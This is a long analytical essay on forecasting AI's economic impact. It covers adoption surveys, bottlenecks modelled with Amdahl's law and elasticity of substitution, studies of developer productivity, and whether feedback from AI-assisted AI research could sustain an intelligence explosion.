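AI seems to overlap little with earlier automation. Acemoglu notes that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. AI tools probably overlap much more with each other, because people use them for a narrow range of work. In a Census Bureau survey of American firms, analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), workers' most common uses of generative AI were writing and editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A forecaster who listed an email assistant, a report writer and a document summariser as three advances would count many of the same hours of work three times.

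A safer method is to list how many hours a week people in an occupation spend on each activity, estimate what share of those hours all the tools together will save, and then add up the savings. This keeps the forecaster from counting more than 100% of an activity's hours as saved, which is an easy mistake to make when adding up savings product by product.

### Having an ability and using it

An AI system that can do a task saves nothing until someone uses it for that task. Surveys of AI use produce very different results, mostly because their questions and respondents differ.

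The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share reached 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes Census figures. It was 17.3% in November 2025, so if it kept rising at the same rate, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029. Older figures from the survey are lower partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", whereas since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

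Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the data released in October and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. Weighting firms by their number of employees therefore makes more sense for a productivity estimate. Bonney and colleagues found that this raised the rate of AI use from 18% to 32% in the months around the end of 2025. Only about a tenth of the firms approached responded, so neither figure is very precise.

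Other surveys find more use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. In a Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of respondents used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026). The respondents had all taken part in the bank's own training programme, so they are hardly typical.

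The gap between trying AI and relying on it also appears in the better samples. Of the firms using AI in Bonney and colleagues' data, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, without handing any over to it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain 1.5 hours of work, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

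Even if AI crosses all twenty thresholds, limited use reduces the total gain proportionally. The twenty groups of tasks add up to a 12% gain if every firm uses the new abilities. If only firms with 32% of all employees use them, the gain is about 3.8%, and if those firms apply them to only half of the relevant work, it is 1.9%.

Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or a little under 0.5% a year. This is several times Acemoglu's rate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. Executives may be poor judges of AI's effect on productivity, but they know how their own firms use it.

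Electricity took decades to have much effect on output. Aghion and Bunel describe how factories at first kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The large gains came in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology's invention, when small motors let owners place each machine where the work required it. Aghion and Bunel date modern AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect a similar delay to end within a few years. A thirty-year delay starting with ChatGPT's release in 2022 would last until the 2050s.

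## When one missing step holds back the rest

A weighted sum gives each advance a fixed value, no matter what else has improved. That works well enough for small savings in separate activities. But many jobs require a series of steps, and the result is worth little until every step is complete.

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a worker one hour. An advance in AI makes one step ten times faster, cutting it to six minutes, so the job takes 9.1 hours and the worker finishes jobs 1.10 times as fast. After five such advances, each on a different step, the job takes 5.5 hours and her speed is 1.82 times the original. After nine, it takes 1.9 hours (5.26 times as fast), and after ten, it takes one hour (10 times as fast).

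Each advance is modest, bringing a gain of about 10% on its own. If ten such gains compounded like the 3% gains in the opening example, the worker would be 2.6 times as fast, but the ten advances together make the worker 10 times as fast. The advances are *complements*, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. This is the most favourable case for the argument from many modest advances.

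The argument is also most fragile here. If any one of the ten advances fails to arrive, the final speed is 5.26 times the original instead of 10 times. The unimproved step takes one of the remaining 1.9 hours, making it a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the gain from improving all the others.

Each advance saves the worker 54 minutes on a job that originally took ten hours. The first raises her speed by about 10%, but the tenth nearly doubles it, because by then the job takes just 1.9 hours. A forecaster who saw the first five advances raise her speed by only 82% could easily conclude, wrongly, that the other five would do little.

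The general formula is

speed = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that the improved steps took and *k* is how many times faster they have become. Engineers call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers that divide a calculation among several processors. For nine advances it gives 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.26. Even if AI did nine steps instantly, the speed would only reach 1/0.1, or 10, the same as from making all ten steps ten times faster.

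Hulten's theorem, the rule behind the weighted sums, overstates the gain when only some steps improve. Each step takes a tenth of the time, so the theorem predicts that a tenfold improvement in one step multiplies the speed by 10^0.1, or 1.26, and that nine such improvements multiply it by 10^0.9, or 7.94. These figures are too high because they keep each step's weight at a tenth even after it gets faster. Once one step of a ten-hour job falls from an hour to six minutes, it makes up only about 1% of the remaining 9.1 hours, and speeding it up further saves almost no time. Acemoglu's sum avoids this error because he added cost savings instead of gains in speed. Nine savings of 9% come to 81%, and a job that takes 19% of the original time runs 5.26 times as fast.

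Because the last few advances add so much, whether AI crosses thresholds together matters even more. Suppose the ten steps correspond to the ten thresholds considered earlier, each with a 30% chance. A fivefold speedup requires at least nine crossings. The chance of that is 0.014% if the thresholds are independent and 6.1% with the strong common cause, which is more than 400 times as high. The same common cause raised the chance of seven or more crossings only 18-fold.

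### How easily one step replaces another

The ten-step job is an extreme case, because extra work on one step never makes up for missing work on another. Real work is often more flexible. For example, a software team can design less carefully if it tests more.

Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). When the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another's, a buyer reduces her use of it relative to the other by about σ percent. When σ is 0, the proportions are fixed, as with bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is 1, each input's share of her budget stays the same as prices change. When σ is above 1, she switches so readily that an input takes a growing share of her budget as it gets cheaper.

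The usual way to put this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (*a*₁*y*₁^ρ + *a*₂*y*₂^ρ + … + *a*ₙ*y*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is total output, each *y* is the amount of one task that people or machines complete, and each *a* is that task's importance. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *y*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *y* grows. Even an infinite amount of one task therefore leaves total output finite.

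Applied to the ten-step job, with a worker who divides her time among the steps as well as possible, the function gives these speeds:

| Elasticity of substitution | One advance | Five | Nine | Ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.10 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 2.08 | 6.18 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 7.94 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 5.50 | 9.10 | 10 |

The weighted sum turns out to be exactly right when σ is 1. If all ten advances arrive, the elasticity makes no difference, because no step is missing. It matters most in between. Five advances raise the speed by 82% if the proportions are fixed and by 450% if σ is 2, so a forecaster who expects AI to improve about half of the steps in most jobs needs an estimate of σ more than she needs a longer list of advances. (Economists usually reserve the word "complements" for inputs with σ below 1, which is narrower than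 being worth more together than separately.)

Where the advances fall also matters. An economy of ten such jobs has a hundred steps in all, and ten advances could be spread across the jobs or concentrated in one. With one advance in each job, every job runs 1.10 times as fast and the economy grows by about 10%. With all ten in the same job, that job runs ten times as fast, but if people want the ten products in fixed proportions, the economy still grows by only 10%, because AI has saved the same nine hours in every hundred. If σ between the products is 1, the economy grows by 26%. A complete set of advances could therefore transform one industry without changing the economy much.

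Baqaee and Farhi's 2019 paper confirmed the weighted sum for small changes, but its main subject was large ones. They added a term for how each activity's share of the economy shifts as its productivity changes. When σ is below 1, an activity's share shrinks as it improves and grows as it deteriorates, so improvements raise output less than the weighted sum implies and setbacks reduce it more. In the ten-step job, making one step ten times faster raises the speed by 10%, but making it ten times slower cuts the speed by 47%. Baqaee and Farhi found that such effects almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s. The growing weight of slowly improving industries also reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by about 20 percentage points.

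### When a step goes wrong

A step can also hold back the others by being unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If a worker gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, the whole job is right only 35% of the time. Raising one step to 99% brings the total to 38%, and raising all ten brings it to 90%.

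With nine steps at 99% and one still at 90%, the total is 82%, so a mediocre step does much less harm here than a slow one did in the speed example. But if one step always fails, the product is worthless however good the other nine are. The O-ring model supports the argument that many modest advances add up when AI raises quality fairly evenly, but counts heavily against it when AI is excellent at most steps and very bad at one.

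In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better. For example, a manager who no longer draws up schedules can spend those hours on other work the business depends on (Agglomerations, *The Last Ten Per Cent*). The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has automated. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even if the machines improve smoothly. If so, gradual technical progress could have little visible effect for a long time, until firms automate many tasks at around the same time.

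### An economy of weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the constant-elasticity function to the whole American economy. Every task in their model is essential, and firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. They set σ at 0.3, based partly on a review of many studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, which they treat as an upper limit for σ. (Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7.) They also note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

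Their account of the past fits the argument from many modest advances fairly well, because it attributes growth mainly to automating more and more tasks. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have achieved little, because the tasks people still did would have held them back.

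The model's predictions for AI are less encouraging. If AI took over all the tasks that software now performs, about 2% of the economy, and did them with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 1%. If it did the same for half of all labour, which is a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. The second result is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

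Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI speeding up both research and production. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, a sign that the equations no longer describe an economy. Incomes become infinite only once machines have taken over every weak link. If 5% of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity on the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the slow rate at which people get better at their work.

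The slow pace in these forecasts depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well. Jones and Tonetti mark their draft as preliminary. They assume people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose partly by introspection. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines performed in each period, and they call this step "heroic". If automation actually moved at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

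According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do. In *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, arguing that automation will come earlier than they allow. The two forecasts can share the same production function, since a task stops being a weak link once a machine can do it. They differ largely in how soon the last few tasks will be automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, much as the ten-step job gains nearly half of its final speed from the last advance.

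### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and compared how each one's output changed.

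The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a recorded set of changes, a *pull request* is a request for colleagues to check changes and merge them into the project, and a *release* is a packaged version for users.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
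| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work unattended add another 34% to commits, for a combined rise of about 180%. Releases rise by only 30% in total, and the unattended agents contribute nothing to that increase because they cannot publish a release themselves. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25 between the code arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next. Amdahl's law gives a similar picture. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would make releases only 1.3 times as frequent if coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release.

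Some of the fall from lines to releases may have other causes. AI tools tend to write longer code for the same purpose, so the increase in lines overstates the gain at the start of the chain. Developers may also now put more software into each release. The effect on releases also varies by tool. It was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code but close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or the agent built into GitHub's editor tools. And people often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy spell. Developers who took up Docker, a tool without AI, still made 23% more commits months later. None of this seems large enough to explain a drop from 180% to 30%, but the estimate of 0.25 is probably much less exact than it looks.

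Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number rose in most of them after mid-2025, but people's total use of new programs in their first three months did not rise in any. The programs may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If users need time, the bottleneck is their attention, which better programming tools would not increase.

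*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

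Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The main estimate, based on the 564 developers with enough data, is that AI contributed a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods give only about 1.14 and 1.18, and the 1.18 estimate is not statistically significant. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain.

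Meanwhile, review became the slow step. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The firm coped mainly by shifting from human to automated review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo their changes more often, which suggests no sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss defects that surface later. The data also don't show how much of the extra code reached customers, because they stop at pull requests, two stages before a release.

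### The case that the hardest steps decide

In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI engineer Zhengdong Wang extend the idea of a bottleneck from one kind of work to the whole economy. They note that income per person in the world's leading economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. They explain this with the economist William Baumol's idea that as some industries become more productive, the ones that do not improve take up a larger share of spending and hold back the average.

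If an economy produced only essays and buildings, and writing made up half of it, making writing a hundred times faster with AI while doing nothing for construction might only double output, according to Amdahl's law. Many real industries resemble construction in this example. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare all involve physical work and heavy regulation, and together they make up over a third of American output. If their productivity stayed the same while everything else became ten times as productive, and people wanted both in fixed proportions, total output could grow to at most 2.5 times its current level.

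Ramani and Wang list many other obstacles. Robots are clumsy, and much expertise has never been written down. Rules and vested interests keep people in jobs that machines could do, such as driving trains on the London Underground. Ramani and Wang argue that the obstacles are "stronger together than they are apart", because AI has to get past all of the essential ones.

The argument is that every advance is needed, and it works well against a lasting acceleration of growth. It is weaker against a large one-off gain, since nine advances out of ten still make the job five times as fast. The obstacles also have to be essential. One of the essay's examples is that police officers still direct rush-hour traffic in San Francisco. That costs the city some wages but holds back very little else. A true bottleneck should take a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper, as healthcare and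 education have done, so a job that machines have not taken over is not necessarily a bottleneck. The essay dates from 2023, and its doubts about language models have held up less well than its doubts about physical work.

### When a bottleneck gives way

One answer is that people will do whatever AI cannot. If an industry depends on 100 tasks and AI can do five, people do the other 95. As AI learns to do more of them, the work speeds up gradually, and no missing ability stops it.

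The ten-step job already assumes that people fill the gaps. After nine advances, the worker still does the tenth step by hand, so her speed is 5.26 times the original. If nobody could do that step, she would finish nothing. Doing it by hand lets her finish, but as long as one step in ten goes at the old human pace, no improvement to the others can raise her speed above 10 times the original.

People can fill the gaps AI leaves when the two can easily pass work to each other, but this doesn't help when the benefit depends on having nobody there. A taxi that drives itself except in rare emergencies still needs a driver in the seat, so it saves almost no wages until it can handle the emergencies too.

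Firms can also rearrange the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain from AI depends on both how many steps it can do and whether those steps are next to each other. Suppose AI speeds up five of the ten steps, and a worker must spend half an hour checking the result each time the work returns to her. If the five steps are consecutive, she checks once, and the job takes 6 hours instead of 10. If they alternate with human steps, she checks five times, and the job takes 8 hours. A firm that can group the AI steps together therefore saves two hours with the same AI.

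Reorganisation helps most when the bottleneck comes from how people arranged the work, as with the central shaft in early electric factories. It helps less when the step is legally or physically necessary. It can also be hard to tell whether a firm has removed a bottleneck or stopped doing the step properly. The software company with the doubled target kept its pull requests moving by replacing human review with automated review. That removed the bottleneck if the automated reviewers are good, but otherwise the faults they miss will cause the firm problems later.

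The remaining possibility is that workers move to the missing step. If ten specialists on an assembly line replace the single worker, and nine stations become ten times faster, the line produces no more than before because the tenth still sets the pace. The whole gain therefore depends on whether the other nine people can change jobs. If they can learn the tenth step, and there is room for them, more than half of the staff end up there and output rises 5.26 times.

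The same assumption affects the estimate that infinitely productive AI on a third of the economy would raise output by less than 20%. Jones and Tonetti hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the people whose work AI has taken over produce nothing else. If those people moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the resources already in place, those tasks would expand by half and total output would rise by about 78%. That figure is too optimistic for the first few years, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician, but it is too pessimistic to assume that all of those people stay idle for good.

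Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, likewise find that productivity depends heavily on the tasks with the fewest workers. Moving people to a scarce step works best when it needs skills close to the ones AI has made plentiful, as when programmers review code instead of writing it. Even the software company, though, ended up with only about half the reviewers it needed to keep each reviewer's workload the same.

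Extra workers can't speed up a step that consists mostly of waiting. Concrete sets no faster with ten workers than with one, and a trial to test whether a drug keeps working for five years takes five years. But such steps delay results more than they limit output. A builder can pour the next foundation while the first one hardens, and a drug company with better candidates can run more trials at once if it can find the patients and the money. The first results would come no sooner, but more results would arrive each year after that.

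## When advances speed up the next advances

The calculations so far assume that using AI has no effect on how soon the next advances arrive. But an AI system that writes code also helps its developers build its successor, so an advance may matter more for the later advances it speeds up than for what it does directly. This effect of AI progress on the speed of further AI progress is called *feedback*.

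Suppose a developer makes one unit of progress, such as a 1% cut in the cost of training a model, and the improved model helps it make *r* further units that it would not otherwise have made. Those bring *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total settles at

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5, for instance, the total gain is twice the original push. Now suppose AI helps its developers through several separate channels, each adding 0.18 to *r*.

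| Channels | *r* | Total progress per unit of original push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.08 | No limit |

Suppose each channel turns one unit of progress into another 0.18 units in the next round. One channel alone then adds 22% to total progress, a modest gain. Five separate gains of 22% would compound to 2.7 times the original, but five channels that feed the same loop give ten times. With a sixth, each round of progress is 8% larger than the one before, and the total grows without limit. The value of 0.18 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the channels one by one.

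### Where the feedback could come from

Adding up channels has a basis in economic theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI development as a network of causes. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its links' elasticities, so three links of 0.5 make a loop of only 0.125. In the simpler versions of the model, the strengths of separate loops add up, and if the total exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or chips from outside.

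Coding is probably the fastest way for AI advances to speed up the next ones. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Another way is to have a model run experiments, testing many small changes to a training method and keeping those that work. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each improvement increased the speed by an average of 4.4%. But when METR gave six AI models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised version, they made only small contributions.

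AI can also help engineers design better chips, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Both are slower than using AI for research. Chan and colleagues note that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. The revenue channel also depends heavily on investors, who still finance most of the laboratories' spending. But revenue could speed up progress even if AI never did any research, because more computing power alone improves models.

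Improvements also spread between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that laboratories can accelerate together even when none of them could alone. With two identical laboratories, for example, each unit of progress at one might bring 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each unit then brings 1.1 further units across the two, which is above the threshold of 1 that neither reaches alone.

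### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out how long each round takes. With six channels, the size of a round doubles after nine rounds. Developers have to train, test and release a new model before it can help them. If each round therefore takes six months, the doubling takes four and a half years. That would be self-sustaining acceleration, but hardly an explosion. Burtsev finds that more money and staff can speed up the process only until the length of the development cycle becomes the limit.

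It would also be hard to tell when *r* had passed 1. After three rounds, the original unit has grown to 3.4 with five channels and 4.5 with six. A company can also make fast progress by hiring more people and buying more chips, so fast progress doesn't prove that feedback is strong.

Another omission is that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest and so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose *r* starts at 1.08 but falls by 0.02 with every round. The rounds grow for a while and then shrink, and total progress stops at about 16 times the original push. Without the sixth channel, *r* starts at 0.90 and falls at the same rate, for a total of 5.8. The sixth channel still nearly triples the result, but it no longer turns a finite total into an infinite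 one, which would require *r* to stay at 1 or above indefinitely.

The channels may also depend on each other, in which case their strengths should not be added. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways in which better AI helps research. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the weaker of the two eventually determines their combined strength, so if each had a strength of 0.9, the result would be 0.9, not 1.8.

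Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the software itself. If AI helps improve only one of the processes in training a model, the others become the bottleneck. Progress then speeds up for a time and stalls, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

Faster progress in AI research also doesn't necessarily carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code run faster, from the broad ones that most work requires. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could accelerate while AI got no better at running a café. The aggregate effect on society depends on how many moderate thresholds outside AI research the faster progress brings closer.

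### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from companies with an interest in the answer.

Anthropic published an index in September 2026 that rates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The scale, which Epoch AI devised, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It either leads or does large parts under close direction for more than 90% of the work. It is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

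Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Its help with other tasks should raise that figure, while the time people spend correcting Claude should lower it. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. A chart from an OpenAI report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers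 find the tools useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

Staff surveys come closer to measuring the effect, though not reliably. Anthropic's researchers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, but METR's trial with programmers showed that people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) had also found serious problems with an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and the framing of its questions. In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

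### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the 4x estimate to calculate how strong the main loop is. In their data, doubling training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency grows as fast as research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

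Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI gave researchers no help then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. On that estimate, AI advances speed up research too little for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

In the sketch, 9% a point corresponds to an *r* of about 0.56 and a multiplier of 2.3. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration, unless much of the effect has yet to arrive or the 4x estimate is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. If the true figure were 2x, *r* would be 0.28 and feedback would make long-run progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

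But the conclusion that the loop is too weak could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5x to 10x. The requirement rises from 15% a point to 42% with the lowest estimate and falls to 7% with the highest, in which case 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the tools improved greatly. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added 19%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

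The calculation also covers only the research loop. In the fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add two economic channels, one through computing power and data for training, the other through computing power for research. If the research loop contributes 0.56, these two would have to supply the other 0.44 for the total to reach the threshold of 1, but nobody has estimated their contribution. Several channels could reach the threshold together even if each is too weak to do so alone, though the economic ones would take longer to take effect.

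Tadepalli is somewhat more optimistic about the strength of feedback. He asks whether software progress would sustain its own acceleration if recent trends continued with no growth in computing power or staff. For that to happen, his measures of capability and efficiency must both exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which leaves the answer almost entirely uncertain. His result is compatible with the finding that feedback is too weak at present, because he is asking where the trend leads rather than how strong feedback is now.

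Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judge that productivity gains have not reached the necessary level but are probably approaching it. They also say historical estimates suggest that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research, provided that nothing else held it back. A lack of computing power might hold it back, because researchers test new ideas by training models. If they need larger tests as the best models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce such an acceleration.

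### Choosing what to try

Ord told Wiblin that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, is credible but that feedback probably won't cause one. He thinks coding may not be what limits AI research. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, noticing which conceptual problems matter and inventing new designs, and he says current systems have not shown they can do these things. In that case, faster coding would help only until researchers ran out of good ideas to code. Even if AI had the full range of research skills, its progress might level off as the remaining problems got harder.

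Ord also describes an effect that would reduce *r* in the sketch. A researcher who gives AI a four-hour task saves the four hours but misses what she would have learned by doing it. If new ideas come from those lessons, relying on AI now could slow her work later.

There is some evidence against Ord's view on choosing experiments. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These are again a company's own figures, and picking the next step in an existing project is a much smaller task than inventing a new kind of model. Ord's objection therefore looks stronger for rare, large ideas than for everyday research decisions. If progress can continue for years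 through improvements like the 82 in the NanoGPT contest, a lack of large ideas may not matter much for a while.

### One missing piece

A rival account holds that a single advance might start a rapid takeoff. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that any of "a dozen different factors" could be the missing piece, such as better long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or AI that can build smarter AI. It compares human brains with chimpanzee brains, which have much the same parts but are a third to a quarter of the size. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards.

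If transformation depends on one missing piece, the advances before it may change the world very little, and forecasters should look mainly for that piece. If the effects of many modest advances accumulate instead, the earlier ones should already be speeding up progress, and forecasters should measure the total effect. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts two futures like these. In one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a "silent intelligence explosion". In the other, AI first transforms many parts of the economy and research, and the explosion comes later. Forethought doubts that planners should concentrate on the silent version, partly because large jumps are rare in the history of technology.

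The two accounts can be hard to tell apart after the event. The six channels in the table are identical, and any one of them alone would add 22%. An observer would still naturally call the sixth the breakthrough, because adding it takes total progress from ten times the original push to no limit. But once all six are in place, removing any one of them would restore the limit.

The supplement's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction fits this reading well. Each neutron releases further neutrons, and the reaction dies out or runs away depending on whether the average is below or above one. A little more uranium can push the average above one, but the last kilogram is no different from the first. Similarly, if any of a dozen factors could complete the set, perhaps none of them is special, and what matters is how much is already in place. The supplement allows that human intelligence may have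 needed many factors that were each good enough.

One advance could still matter more than all the others combined, regardless of when it arrived. AI that could learn a new job as quickly as a person might be such an advance. Rival laboratories may provide some evidence, because they adopt new methods in different orders. If a method produces a takeoff at every laboratory that introduces it, even those lacking most of the other advances, that method was the decisive one. If it does so only at laboratories that already have the other advances, those mattered too.

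## Many moderate dangers at once

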